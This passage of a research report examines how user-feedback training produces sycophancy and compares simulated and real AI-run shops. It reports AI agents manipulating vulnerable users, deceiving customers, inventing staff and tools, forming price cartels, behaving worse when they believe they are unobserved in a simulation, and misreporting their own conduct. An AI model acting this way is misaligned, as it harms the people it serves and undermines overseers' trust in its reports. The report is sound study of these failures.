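Other changes to the training also move the threshold. If fresher data or a new way of handling memories reduced the main reward's penalty for flattery from 0.3 to 0.1, the threshold would fall from 0.25 to 0.10. A feedback weight of 0.15 would then be harmful only in combination with the other change. Two changes can therefore each pass their own tests but fail together, which is what OpenAI suspects happened. It is not public whether the real weights were near such a threshold.

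The threshold determines only the direction of the shift. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) calculates its size. In the paper's idealised version of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), training multiplies the probability of each reply by exp(β·r), then rescales the probabilities to sum to one. Here r is the reward for the reply, and β measures how strongly training favours high rewards.

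In the example, suppose the old model flatters in 20% of cases. If flattery earns 0.06 points more than honesty, its share rises to 31% with a β of 10 and to 45% with a β of 20. If it earns 0.06 points less, its share falls to 12% or 7%. A modest change in one weight can therefore lead to very different models if β is large.

Shapira and colleagues prove that training makes a behaviour more common exactly when, among the old model's replies, the behaviour has a positive covariance with exp(β·r). Training therefore hardly changes a behaviour that the old model almost always or almost never shows, so the April update should have had the largest effect on prompts where the old model sometimes flattered the user and sometimes did not. When training optimizes strongly for reward, a few flattering replies with extremely high rewards can also make flattery more common even if the average flattering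 reply has a lower reward than the average honest one, so a developer who compares average rewards could miss the problem.

They also checked how often real reward models favour agreement. They took factual questions in which the user states a wrong belief and, for each, generated 64 replies that went along with the error and 64 that corrected it. When public reward models scored the replies, the agreeing ones scored higher on average for roughly 30% to 40% of the prompts. The team then had an ordinary instruction-tuned model write N replies to each prompt and kept the one with the highest score, a method called best-of-N. As N grew, sycophancy rose on the prompts where the reward favoured agreement and fell on the others.

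So the measured reward predicted the direction of the change. But these reward models gave higher scores to correction on most prompts, and none of them was trained on click data from ChatGPT. Shapira and colleagues say the April episode is consistent with their theory but do not try to model it.

### Simulated users who click thumbs-up

Five months before the update, *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) described an experiment that repeatedly trained a model on feedback from simulated users. The team started with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small, safety-trained open model from Meta. In each round, the model talked to users played by another language model, which also rated the conversations. The team then trained the model on the conversations with especially good or bad ratings and used the updated model in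 the next round. The training method, Kahneman-Tversky Optimization, can learn from single ratings instead of comparisons between replies.

The conversations came from four settings. In the first, users told a therapy chatbot that they wanted to do something harmful, such as take drugs, and gave good ratings when it encouraged them. In the second, a chatbot tried to book a ticket with a tool that failed, and users could not see the failure. In the third, users were unsure whether to do something harmful, and in the fourth, users had strong political opinions.

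Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds in all four settings. The therapy chatbot supported drug use and violence, and the booking chatbot falsely claimed to have bought tickets. The political chatbot was sycophantic before training and ended up agreeing with even the most extreme views.

Users would probably not all reward a therapist for encouraging drug use, so the researchers repeated the therapy experiment with a mixture of users, most of whom gave sensible ratings. Even when only 2% of the users were open to manipulation, the model learned to recognise them from what it knew about their character. It encouraged drug use only among them and treated the other 98% properly.

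Published benchmarks for sycophancy and toxicity often missed the change, with the most harmful models scoring about the same as the original. When only 2% of the users were vulnerable, the difference disappeared altogether. Mixing safety data into the training improved the benchmark scores but did not help much, even when it made up as much as 75% of the data.

OpenAI's offline evaluations of the April update also looked good, so the simulations anticipated one part of the episode. But the simulated therapist harmed a small minority of users in ways that would have been difficult to notice from outside, whereas the April model flattered so many people so openly that OpenAI had to act within three days. Williams and colleagues also trained mostly on the simulated ratings alone, equivalent to a feedback weight of 1 in the worked example, while OpenAI combined its user-feedback signal with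 others meant to hold sycophancy in check. Most importantly, the simulated users rated honesty badly because the researchers had written them that way. The experiment shows what a model learns if users behave like this, but it can't measure how many real users do.

The number of rounds matters too. Williams and colleagues repeated the loop until the ratings stopped improving, but OpenAI's posts describe a single update. If one round was enough to produce the April behaviour, a laboratory experiment that needs several is not a compressed version of what happened.

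### Real users' reactions at Meta

Meta has published the closest thing to the April training recipe, with real users and known weights. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) used the heart emoji that people can attach to replies from Meta's chatbot, Meta AI. Only about one reply in a thousand receives a heart. The team selected a million replies so that 10% had hearts, then trained a reward model to predict whether a reply would get one.

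They then trained three versions of a Llama 3 model with 70 billion parameters. All three weighted helpfulness at 0.7 and safety at 0.3, and the weight on hearts was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. In an A/B test, each version answered at least a million prompts from real users.

| Weight on hearts | Change in the rate of hearts | Change in the helpfulness score | Replies containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | baseline | baseline | 0.72% |
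| 0.1 | +9.7% | about −4% | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | about −16% | 2.8% |

The most visible change was a more positive and "bubbly" tone, and the rate of hearts rose most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The word "bye" also became more common because people often leave a heart at the end of a conversation. The model with the highest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not finished. Both heart-trained models asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline.

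This resembles the early reports about GPT-4o, but Han and colleagues did not measure sycophancy, so it is unknown whether the heart-trained models agreed with false claims more often than the baseline. A cheerful reply can still tell users that they are wrong, but there is some reason for concern because the reward model was poor at distinguishing factual replies from false ones and sometimes marked down justified refusals.

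The paper also shows that a company can predict its own metric very well without learning much about sycophancy. Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in hearts from real users. Han and colleagues recommend using this score to block releases that users would like less, together with separate checks on helpfulness, factual accuracy and safety. Without those checks, relying on the score would favour a flattering model over an honest one if users gave the flattering model more hearts.

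### Do users reward flattery?

The result of the worked example depends on u, the extra credit that users give to flattery. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has published some evidence on this from real user feedback. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026) looked for conversations in which Claude might distort a user's beliefs, value judgments or actions, for example by confirming that people were persecuting the user. Among conversations with user feedback, those with a moderate or severe risk of such distortion received thumbs-up at a higher rate than average.

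Thumbs-up clicks can therefore favour the kind of reply that OpenAI later regretted. But this is a correlation among people who chose to leave feedback, and nobody trained a model on these clicks to test the effect. Sharma and colleagues found that such conversations became more common in the feedback data between late 2024 and late 2025, especially after May 2025. They can't say whether the cause was a new model, different users or growing trust in AI.

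*From Preference Data to Personalization* (Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues, 2026), a study by researchers at Meta, found a weaker preference. The researchers graded replies in three public datasets of people's comparisons between chatbot answers. They counted how often the preferred reply agreed more with the user than the rejected one, and subtracted how often it agreed less. The difference was +10.6 points in a dataset from Anthropic, +8.6 in Chatbot Arena, where members of the public vote on answers, and +1.5 in Community Alignment, a dataset with annotators from five countries. In many cases the preference was harmless because the user was right.

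When a user made an invalid claim about a moral or personal matter, Chatbot Arena's voters preferred the more agreeable reply by 23.4 points, while the Community Alignment annotators slightly preferred the less agreeable one. Shapira and colleagues conjecture that people reward agreement more when they rate replies to their own prompts, since they may share the mistake in the prompt. ChatGPT users who click thumbs-up are also rating replies to their own prompts. The Chatbot Arena result fits the conjecture but supports it only weakly, because the datasets differ in many other ways.

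The main reward can also favour flattery if its developers describe good behaviour carelessly. Bhattacharjee and colleagues asked a language model to write grading instructions for values such as supportiveness and social harmony. The social harmony instructions rewarded replies that avoid corrections "even when the user is factually wrong". The team then trained Llama 3.2 3B, a very small model, with a judge that followed these instructions, and compared it with a copy trained with a judge that favoured the opposite of the value.

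They did this for 20 values, and in every case the model trained with the judge that emphasised the value agreed inappropriately more often, by 2.95 percentage points on average (39.88% against 36.93%). Compared with a neutral judge, the rise was about two points. The gap grew from 1.07 points after 250 steps to 2.95 after 1,000, and was still growing when training stopped. But the team had picked these values because they seemed likely to produce sycophancy, and 20 randomly chosen values increased it in some cases and reduced it in others. No model in this study was trained on human preferences, so the experiment tests the effect of careless instructions and leaves the effect of thumbs-up clicks unknown.

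### Sycophancy that was already there

Two further studies suggest that feedback may get too much of the blame for sycophancy. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) measured sycophancy at each stage of training in three open models, SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3, whose developers published the intermediate versions. It tested each model on three benchmarks, which gave nine comparisons. Preference training, which followed training on example answers, raised sycophancy in only four of them, by an average of 4.2 points. In the other five it lowered the score or left it unchanged.

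Much of the sycophancy was already present in models that had only learned to predict text. On a benchmark where users describe their views and ask the model to choose between two positions, these models sided with the user about 72% of the time. After training on example answers, the figure was between 80% and 92%. The largest later increase on this benchmark was in OLMo 3, from 82% to 94%. It happened in a final training stage that rewards answers whose correctness a program can verify and does not use human preferences.

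*Linear Probe Penalties Reduce LLM Sycophancy* (2024) reports a similar result from comparing the open model OpenChat-3.5 with Starling-LM, the same model after reinforcement learning with a reward model. The test measured how much comments on 100 poems changed with the user's stated opinion of the poem. Starling-LM was clearly sycophantic, but only slightly more so than OpenChat-3.5. When the same reward model picked the best of N replies, sycophancy fell as N grew.

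These results don't contradict OpenAI's account of the April update, since these models did not train on live clicks. But they suggest that GPT-4o may have tended to flatter since its earlier training, in which case the update only needed to weaken the signal suppressing that tendency. The new feedback signal may instead have taught it to flatter. OpenAI mentions both possibilities, since it says that the changes weakened the primary signal and that user feedback probably amplified the shift. If clicks teach flattery, developers can address the problem by cleaning up the click data, but if the update diluted the signal that suppressed flattery, any new reward signal could do the same damage.

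### No study has reproduced the April update

A retrospective test of the April update would need to start from OpenAI's pre-update model, apply the same changes and measure sycophancy. No published study does this. The table compares four of the studies described above with OpenAI's account of its update.

| Study | Reactions of real users | Feedback combined with other rewards | Sycophancy measured |
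|---|---|---|---|
| Williams and colleagues, 2024 | no, simulated | no, apart from runs with added safety data | yes |
| Han and colleagues | yes | yes | no, only tone |
| Shapira and colleagues | no, public reward models | no | yes |
| Bhattacharjee and colleagues | no, a language model as judge | no | yes |

These studies show that the mechanism can work, and under which conditions, but not that it caused the April episode. The Meta study is the closest match, but Han and colleagues applied each reward to its own set of prompts. In the worked example, and probably at OpenAI, several signals score the same reply and can cancel each other out.

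OpenAI's later replay study can't fill the gap, because it starts with GPT-5, months after the April update, and has no category for sycophancy.

### The experiment that would settle it

The missing experiment is an ablation that would start from the GPT-4o version in use before 24 April and repeat the post-training with different combinations of the three changes to see what each contributes.

| Training run | Question it answers |
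|---|---|
| Old recipe, repeated without changes | How much does retraining alone change the model? |
| Old recipe plus one change (three runs) | Does feedback, memory or fresher data cause sycophancy alone? |
| Old recipe plus two changes (three runs) | Which pairs reinforce each other? |
| Old recipe plus all three changes | Are the three together enough? |
| Old recipe plus a meaningless signal with the weight of the feedback signal | Is it enough to dilute the primary reward? |
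| The update as released | Did the changes that OpenAI did not name play a part? |

Suppose a model retrained with the old recipe flatters users in 10% of test replies. Adding feedback alone raises this to 14%, and adding memory or fresher data alone raises it to 11%. If the effects added up, a model with all three changes would reach 16%. If it reaches 30% instead, the other 14 points come from the combination, and OpenAI was right to blame the combination in its early assessment. If feedback alone gives 30%, the assessment understated the effect of the thumbs-up signal.

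The nine new runs would take a considerable but not unreasonable amount of computing time. Meta trained each of its versions on 256 processors in one to two days. At that rate, the new runs would take nine to 18 days on the same processors, or twice as long if the team repeated each run to see how much the results vary by chance. GPT-4o may well be more expensive to train.

The test prompts matter as much as the runs. Some prompts should contain true claims, so that a model doesn't look sycophantic for agreeing with a user who is right. Others need stored memories about the user, because a change to memory may have no visible effect in an empty chat. Bhattacharjee and colleagues found that placing a short profile of the user directly before the question raised inappropriate agreement by about seven points across 14 models. The team should also repeat OpenAI's original offline evaluations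 on every version. In a faithful reproduction, the model would flatter users and those evaluations would not detect it.

The other major GPT-4o updates would serve as comparison cases. OpenAI counts five since May 2024, apparently including the April one, and describes no similar shift after the others. If a laboratory method also predicts a jump in sycophancy for those updates, it is only detecting that OpenAI retrained the model. A forecast of no change would be right for most updates but badly wrong for April, so a useful method has to predict the April jump without predicting one for the others.

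With only five updates, however, a method that guessed at random would still rank April's first one time in five. Some of the other updates may also have increased sycophancy. eWeek blamed the 27 March update, and OpenAI's release process had no sycophancy evaluation at the time, so a smaller rise could have gone unnoticed. The researchers would have to measure sycophancy in all the old versions before treating any of them as normal. Because the outcome of the April update is already known, they would also have to settle the prompts and scoring before the first run.

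Only OpenAI could run the full experiment. It has the reward models and the clicks, and it must have kept the earlier version at least until restoring it on 28 April. According to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026 but did not change developers' access at that time. This rules out a new A/B test in ChatGPT under ordinary conditions, but retraining and offline tests need only the stored models and data. OpenAI could let outside researchers choose the prompts and score the results without giving them the clicks.

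If Meta still has the three versions from its heart experiment, it could answer a smaller question without training anything by giving them a sycophancy test. The results would show for the first time whether a reward from real users' reactions makes a deployed chatbot agree with false claims more often, and whether the effect grows with the reward's weight.

Academic researchers could run a version of this experiment on the open models that Yang and colleagues studied. They could take one of these models before its preference training, train it with one reward based on Chatbot Arena votes and a second that penalises flattery, and raise the first reward's weight in small steps. If the worked example is roughly right, sycophancy should stay low at first and then rise once the weight passes a threshold. That threshold would depend on the rewards they used, so the experiment would not show how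 close OpenAI's reward weights came to one.

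## AI-run shops: Vending-Bench beside Project Vend

Outsiders can't rerun OpenAI's April update, but a shop is small enough for one team to build both a simulated version and a real one. In February 2025, Andon Labs, a young AI safety company, published Vending-Bench, a simulation in which a language model runs a vending machine. By the end of March it had an agent running a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office, an experiment called Project Vend. The two form a matched pair, meaning a simulation and a real deployment of the same task, ideally with the same model.

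The first shop matched the simulation more closely in its software than in its model. In Latent Space's *Reality*, a podcast interview, Andon's founders Lukas Petersson and Axel Backlund say the shop ran on almost exactly the same code, with the simulated parts swapped out. Petersson recalls that the shop used Claude Sonnet 3.5, which the simulation had tested, but Anthropic says it used Sonnet 3.7, which the published simulation did not include.

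### The simulated vending machine

*Vending-Bench* (Backlund and Petersson, 2025) gave each model $500 and a vending machine with 12 slots, and charged it $2 a day. The agent had to find wholesalers on the web, order goods by email and set prices. It instructed a second agent to stock the machine and collect the cash. GPT-4o wrote the wholesalers' replies, using information about real firms.

Vending-Bench simulated customers with a formula. For each product, GPT-4o estimated a reference price, a normal level of sales and a price elasticity, which determines how far sales fall when the price rises. For example, if a drink normally sells ten cans a day at $2 and has an elasticity of −1.5, raising the price by 20% to $2.40 cuts sales by 30% to seven cans. The program then adjusted for the weekday, month, weather and variety of products, and added random noise. The simulated customers could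 not complain to the agent or ask for a discount.

A run ended after 2,000 messages, or earlier if the agent failed to pay the fee for ten days in a row. Most runs took five to ten hours of real time, and the longest covered 222 simulated days. Each model had five runs. For comparison, one person with no prior knowledge of the task played for five hours.

| | Mean final net worth | Worst run | Mean day on which sales stopped |
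|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | $2,218 | $476 | 102 |
| o3-mini | $907 | $369 | 86 |
| Human, one run | $844 | $844 | 67 (end of the run) |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | $594 | $439 | 35 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | $373 | $264 | 8 |
| GPT-4o | $335 | $266 | 65 |

Net worth includes unsold stock at its wholesale price. Results varied widely between runs. Claude 3.5 Sonnet had a much higher average net worth than the human, but it increased its net worth in only three of its five runs, and only one of them ended with more than the original $500 in cash.

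### Meltdowns

Most of the failures began with the same small mistake. The agent tried to have the machine restocked on the morning of the expected delivery date in a wholesaler's email, but the goods would arrive only later that day, so the restocking failed with an error. A person would probably have checked again in the afternoon, but many agents never recovered.

In its shortest run, of about 18 simulated days, Claude 3.5 Sonnet declared the business closed. When the $2 fee kept leaving its account, it reported a cybercrime to the FBI. Claude 3.5 Haiku accused a supplier of keeping its money and gave him shorter and shorter deadlines, down to one second, although the goods had arrived. In one run, o3-mini began describing its tool calls in words instead of making them, and made no working call for about 1,300 messages. A few agents recovered. Gemini 2.0 Flash lamented its fate for hundreds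 of messages, then noticed the date on an old email, restocked the machine and made some sales.

There is only weak evidence that full context windows caused sales to stop. Each agent could see only the last 30,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) of its history, so the window filled up early in most runs. Across the nine models, Backlund and Petersson found a correlation of only 0.167 between the average day on which a model's window filled and the average day on which its sales stopped.

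That figure depends heavily on Gemini 2.0 Pro, which stopped selling on day 25 but did not fill its window until day 111. Without it, the correlation across the other eight models is about 0.81. This does not prove that full windows cause meltdowns, because a model that sends few messages per day will both fill its window and stop selling late. Claude 3.5 Sonnet provides better evidence, since it kept selling for an average of 51 days after its window was full. Context length may still play some part. GPT-4o mini did worse with larger windows when the team varied the size, and in the Latent Space interview the founders attribute the crashes to very full context windows, which goes further than their paper.

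In this case of drift through context, the contents of the window probably mattered more than how full it was. Once an agent had written several emergency notices, it reread them before each new message, and the only reply it got was an automatic reminder to continue its mission.

### The shop in Anthropic's office

The real shop was a small refrigerator with baskets on top and an iPad for payment. Willison, in *Project Vend*, quotes the agent's instructions to make a profit and the warning that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below $0. The agent, nicknamed Claudius, could search the web, keep notes and change prices. Andon's staff restocked the shop and secretly acted as the wholesaler. Unlike in the simulation, customers could write to the agent on Slack. The experiment lasted about a month, according to PYMNTS's *AI Agents Do Well in Simulations, Falter in Real-World Shopkeeping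 Test*.

The shop lost money. Anthropic attributes the steepest fall to a large purchase of metal cubes, which Claudius sold for less than it had paid. Employees had started ordering the cubes after one of them jokingly asked for a tungsten cube. Claudius gave discount codes to people who argued for them, and gave some items away. It ignored an offer of $100 for a six-pack of soft drinks that cost $15 online. For a while, it told customers to send payments to an account that did not exist.

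In one exchange especially relevant to drift, an employee asked why Claudius offered a 25% discount to Anthropic employees when they were 99% of its customers. After some discussion, Claudius announced it would abolish discount codes, but within days it was handing them out again. Correcting the agent in conversation had no lasting effect, although Claudius had a tool for keeping notes.

On 31 March, Claudius referred to a conversation about restocking with Sarah, a nonexistent employee of Andon Labs. When a real employee pointed this out, Claudius threatened to find another restocking service. Overnight, it claimed to have visited the Simpsons' fictional address to sign a contract. The next morning, it promised to deliver products in person wearing a blue blazer and a red tie. After employees objected that a language model can't wear clothes, it sent many emails to Anthropic's security team.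 Its notes then described a meeting with security that never happened, in which it was told that the episode was an April Fool's joke, and it went back to work. Anthropic does not know what triggered the episode or how Claudius recovered.

Other AI-run shops also struggled to make money. By August 2025, Andon Labs had seven machines in the offices of AI and related companies, run by six different language models, with more than 500 users. The company's *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) says that none had made a meaningful profit, even though its staff regularly intervened. One agent ran a "happy hour" in which it offered a Tesla Cybertruck for $1 and sold a customer $50,000 of store credit for $1,000. It later asked Andon Labs for guidance and cancelled the happy-hour orders.

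### Failure by failure

*AutoVend* (2026), a more recent benchmark for AI-run vending businesses, argues that final outcomes reveal little about why an agent succeeds or fails. That is true here. Claude 3.5 Sonnet failed to increase its net worth in two of five simulated runs, so it is not surprising that one real shop lost money. The reasons for the losses are more informative than the losses themselves. The table compares the original simulation with the real shops of 2025.

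| Failure | In the simulation | In the real shops | Found in |
|---|---|---|---|
| False beliefs about money or stock | agents treated orders as delivered too early | Claudius gave out a payment account that did not exist | both |
| Prices too low | GPT-4o mini sold more than the human but ended with less | Claudius sold metal cubes below cost | both |
| Escalating reactions to a setback | report to the FBI, one-second ultimatum | threats over restocking, emails to security | both |
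| Sales stop for good | the usual end of a run | not reported | simulation only |
| Agent can't call its tools any more | o3-mini, for about 1,300 messages | not reported | simulation only |
| Discounts and gifts won by persuasion | impossible | frequent | field only |
| Invented staff or tools to satisfy a questioner | no questioners | several cases | field only |
| Agent claims to be a person | not reported | 31 March to 1 April | field only |

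Vending-Bench predicted the agent's odd behaviour in Project Vend better than it predicted how the shop lost money. In simulated runs, agents usually failed because they could not get goods into the machine. Claudius tracked its stock and reordered in time, but lost money by giving too much away. Vending-Bench made no prediction about two of the failures seen only in the real shop, because it had no customers who could talk.

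Some failures appeared only in the simulation, perhaps because people were around to intervene in the real shops. Someone there would notice within hours if the agent stopped working, and Andon's staff could restart it or remind it of its goals. Andon Labs says such reminders help keep agents on track. These interventions make it harder to estimate how often a real agent would have stopped trading if left alone.

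### Were the customers the difference?

Petersson told PYMNTS that the biggest reason for the gap between simulation and reality was that human customers could interact with the agent. The article says AI bots played the customers in the simulation, but the published version used a formula instead, so the contrast with human customers was even greater than the article suggests.

There is good evidence for his explanation. The shop reused the simulation's code, so the software is less likely to have caused the gap, and most of the losses Anthropic describes began with a conversation. Agents in other offices were also too eager to please customers, although they ran on different models.

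A later trial comes close to an experiment on this question. After Anthropic's own staff had spent months pressing Claudius for deals, the company let *Wall Street Journal* reporters run a version of the shop in their newsroom. According to Futurism, the shop started with $1,000 and had a second agent as its manager. It bought a PlayStation 5, several bottles of wine and a live fish, and ended in financial ruin. A similar arrangement at Anthropic had by then mostly stopped losing money. New customers who wanted to break the system probably explain much of the difference, though this was a single trial.

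The simulation and the shop also differed in other ways, as the table shows.

| Difference | Vending-Bench | Project Vend, phase one | Could it explain the losses? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model | nine models, not Sonnet 3.7 | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | possibly, but other models also failed to make a profit |
| Range of goods | what fits in 12 slots | almost anything a customer requests | yes, for the metal cubes |
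| Conversations with customers | none | many, on Slack | yes, for discounts and gifts |
| Number of trials | five per model | one | yes, chance alone could produce a loss |

The effects of conversation and range of goods are hard to separate, because the odd requests arrived through Slack. Customers also can't explain all of Claudius's errors. It invented Sarah in connection with restocking without being asked, and its failure to raise prices when demand was high has little to do with persuasion.

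Petersson's explanation also combines two claims, that the shop's customers could talk and that they were human. Simulated customers can talk too, as those in Nubank's bank simulation did. To separate the two claims, Andon Labs could add simulated customers who haggle to the original Vending-Bench. If agents then gave away as much as Claudius did, the missing conversations would explain most of the gap. If they gave away much less, something about real people would be responsible, such as their inventiveness or persistence. Andon Labs could also run a real shop without Slack for a month.

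The real customers were unusual, too. Anthropic's employees immediately tried to make Claudius misbehave, and Andon Labs counted several attempts to trick its agents on most days at every site. The company accepts that this makes the shops less realistic because it gets free testing. The deployment record is therefore partly a stress test, and a simulation that matched it perfectly might overstate how much an agent would lose in an ordinary office.

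The real agents behaved most like the simulated ones when nobody else was around. Anthropic's staff sometimes woke up to find that Claudius and its manager agent had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence". The manager also wrote pages about a "nuclear payment" crisis after Andon's staff were slow to answer refund requests. In the Latent Space interview, Petersson suggests that the agents' context fills up with their own messages instead of outside information. The simulated meltdowns fit this description. Vending-Bench may therefore be a reasonable model of an unsupervised agent but a poor model of one that talks to customers all day.

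The number of messages also affects how simulated time compares with real time. In the longest simulated run, the agent sent and received at most about nine messages per simulated day. A shop with many simultaneous Slack conversations could handle more messages in a week than the simulation did in a month. Neither company has published the message counts needed to compare the two directly.

### A shop rebuilt while it was open

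Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), the report on phase two, describes a much better business. Weeks with a negative profit margin had largely disappeared. It is tempting to credit the newer models, Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, but Anthropic and Andon Labs changed many other things at the same time:

- Claudius could see what it had paid for each item, look up prices in a web browser and track its customers in a database.
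- New instructions made it check prices and delivery times before it made an offer.
- A manager agent, Seymour Cash, set sales targets and had to approve financial decisions.
- Another agent, Clothius, took over custom T-shirts and other merchandise.
- New machines opened in San Francisco, New York and London.

Anthropic says its employees had begun to tire of pressing Claudius for deals, so the customers had changed as well as the shop. Anthropic's profit chart combines all locations, so total profit could rise just because there were more machines. The company also says the two phases aren't clearly separated, because it kept changing the system throughout.

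Anthropic considers the compulsory checks one of the most effective changes and doubts that the manager, Seymour Cash, helped. After Seymour Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. But the manager approved about eight times as many requests for lenient treatment as it refused, tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits.

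The drop in discounts could mislead anyone who compares the record with a simulation. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the shop used to give 50 discounts a month worth $4 each and 10 refunds worth $15 each, for a total of $350. After the change, it gives 10 discounts and 30 refunds a month, for a total of $490. A simulation that predicted fewer discounts would be right, but the shop would be giving away more money than before.

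To isolate the effect of the model, the team would have had to change only the model in one shop and run it for several weeks, ideally with a second shop as a control. The published profits can't show what Sonnet 4.5 would have earned with the phase-one tools, or Sonnet 3.7 with the new ones. They do show that a determined team can make such a shop work better, which is useful to know but hard to compare with a simulation's forecast for a model.

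### Vending-Bench 2 and lessons from the field

Andon Labs also revised the simulation. Epoch AI's *Vending-Bench 2* describes five runs per model, each lasting a simulated year, in which some suppliers try to cheat the agent, deliveries arrive late or not at all, and customers demand refunds. The score is the agent's bank balance at the end of the year. In a variant called Arena, several agents run competing machines and can email each other. Andon Labs' founders told Latent Space that current models survive the whole year every time, whereas early models usually crashed.

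Epoch AI says the new version builds on lessons from real deployments. This makes it more useful for comparing models, but weakens it as evidence that simulations predict how agents behave in real deployments. Suppose a real shop gives away 10% of its stock to insistent customers. The developers add insistent customers to the simulation and adjust them until simulated agents also give away about 10%. The simulation then matches the record only because the developers used the record to build it, and they could have matched any other percentage in the same way.

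The problem remains even if nobody adjusts the numbers. If a designer adds refund demands to a simulation because real customers asked for refunds, the resulting refund disputes can't count as a successful prediction. Epoch AI does not say which feature came from which incident, so we can't tell which parts of the 2025 record are still usable as a test. Late deliveries, for example, might have been added because of the real shops or because of the meltdowns in the first simulation.

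A fair test would be to forecast a shop's results before it opens. If the revised version predicts that a new model will give away 4% of its stock, and a shop that opens afterwards gives away 5%, the agreement is evidence for the revised version. Behaviour that appears in the simulation without being built in can also be informative if it later appears in a real shop.

Arena has produced such behaviour. Based on roughly ten runs per model, the founders say that Claude Opus 4.6 and several later Claude models formed price cartels and lied, for instance by promising a customer a refund and deliberately not paying it, while recent models from OpenAI and Google almost never did. In the real shops of 2025, almost all the deception that Andon Labs found consisted instead of agents inventing things to please customers. One agent, for example, claimed to have a tool for filling Amazon carts and described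 it in detail when a founder questioned it.

The models were different, so the contrast does not show that the simulation is wrong, but the setting also differed. According to notes on an Anthropic safety report, *Andon Labs*, the Arena instructions threaten underperforming agents with shutdown, which goes beyond the bankruptcy warning in Claudius's instructions. In the founders' experiments, agents behaved worse when told they were in a simulation, and stopped misbehaving when told that only ethical conduct counted. Some agents treat the setting as simulated without being told. In the conference talk *Vending-Bench*, Petersson (2026) describes how Fable, a later Anthropic model, considered withholding a refund because the customer was simulated and could not be harmed.

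### The shops and the café of 2026

By mid-2026, Andon Labs had moved on from vending machines to larger businesses. A Claude-based agent called Luna runs Andon Market, a San Francisco shop with a three-year lease, and another agent runs a café in Stockholm. Both hired human staff after phone interviews. An employee told Sources' *What happens when AI runs a store* that her interview had gone smoothly, except that Luna did not reveal it was an AI until near the end.

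The businesses are doing less well than the vending machines. Petersson said the café had lost 6,000 (he gave no currency) within a few months under Gemini 3.1 Pro. The team then switched to GPT-5.5, which seemed to do better and was harder to trick than Gemini, which had agreed to a 99% discount. But Gemini had also managed the opening, when newspaper coverage brought in unusually many customers, and the profit chart leaves out fixed costs. Petersson says the setting is too messy for a firm comparison.

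Accounts of Andon Market also conflict. *On Running a Real Business*, posted in Luna's name 13 days after the opening, reports growing revenue, while Petersson later said that the shop was not doing well. Both could be true, since revenue can grow while a shop loses money. But Luna's own accounts are unreliable. It once stopped using its scheduling tool, lost track of the staff rota in its notes and closed on a weekend for which it had already scheduled staff. When asked about this, it said it had closed the shop to let the team recharge.

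Several of the new failures involve things that a vending machine doesn't have. The café's agent bought a large quantity of tomatoes two weeks before the opening, and they rotted. Later, GPT-5.5 defended its opening hours by saying that the café made no sales outside them, although it had never been open at other times. A vending machine sells around the clock and needs no staff rota, so Vending-Bench could not have predicted these mistakes. It also could not have predicted much about the problems of serving many people at once. *Anthropic’s office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an Andon agent that took orders from about 25 *Fortune* journalists, recorded some items as bought when they weren't, and hurriedly ordered everything the night before the event.

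For vending machines, the gap between simulation and reality may have reversed. In 2025, the best simulated agents beat the human while the real shop lost money. By June 2026, Petersson was telling *Fortune* that he didn't think humans could do much better than the AI running the real machine. Yet Andon Labs estimates that a skilled human could earn about $63,000 a year in Vending-Bench 2, and according to Epoch AI the best models earn only a small fraction of that. One possible reason is that an office fridge can make only a limited profit, even with a brilliant manager. The $63,000 estimate may also be too high, or Petersson may be too optimistic, since he has published no human result from a comparable real machine.

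Neither his talk nor the interview compares a model's simulated score with the same model's earnings in a real shop. Petersson ranks GPT-5.5 third in Vending-Bench 2, behind Claude Opus 4.7 and GLM-5.2, so it should rank above Gemini 3.1 Pro if that model has been tested. That would agree with the café's apparent improvement, but a single comparison would agree by chance half the time. Andon Labs could run a better test with two similar vending machines, one using Claude Opus 4.7 and the other Opus 4.8. Opus 4.8 did much worse in the simulation, which Petersson attributes to Anthropic's removal of some business training, and the test could check whether the difference also appears with real customers.

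### Restarting from a real history

Andon Labs has also begun to combine the two approaches by copying a real agent's accumulated history and surroundings at a chosen moment, then continuing in simulation. The copy's records contain real customers and past orders instead of an invented background, and the team can repeat the same moment as often as it likes. Petersson says this method greatly reduces the signs that an agent has detected that it is in a simulation, especially in the first few turns.

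The team tried this on an incident at one of its AI-run radio stations, where a Gemini model had agreed to play a song closely associated with Nazi marches. It replayed the request 25 times with each of four models. Grok 4.3 played the song in over 90% of the trials and Gemini 3.5 Flash in about half, while Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 never did. However, a model that would play the song 11% of the time has about a one in twenty chance of refusing in all 25 trials.

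This shows that the real incident was not a fluke, at least for Gemini. It can't show whether the simulated rate is correct, because the real request happened only once and the team chose that moment because something had gone wrong. The other models also took over a station that a Gemini model had been running, much as OpenAI's new models continued conversations that older models had written.

Other evidence suggests that real material makes simulations more convincing. Researchers at Anthropic gave an automated auditor the prompts, tools and code from real deployments. In scenarios that tempt a model to cheat on its task, the share of simulated transcripts that a judge model mistook for real ones rose from 4.6% to 32.8%. A judge guessing at random would be fooled about 50% of the time. In very dramatic or implausible scenarios, the task itself revealed that the transcript was simulated.

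A copied history is best suited to testing a single decision, because simulated customers take over after the copy and the test gradually becomes less realistic. Andon Labs can use this method to see how an agent with three months of real experience responds to one request. To learn how a fourth month would change the agent, it would still need simulated customers who behave like real ones for a month.

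## The AI Village and laboratory studies of goal drift

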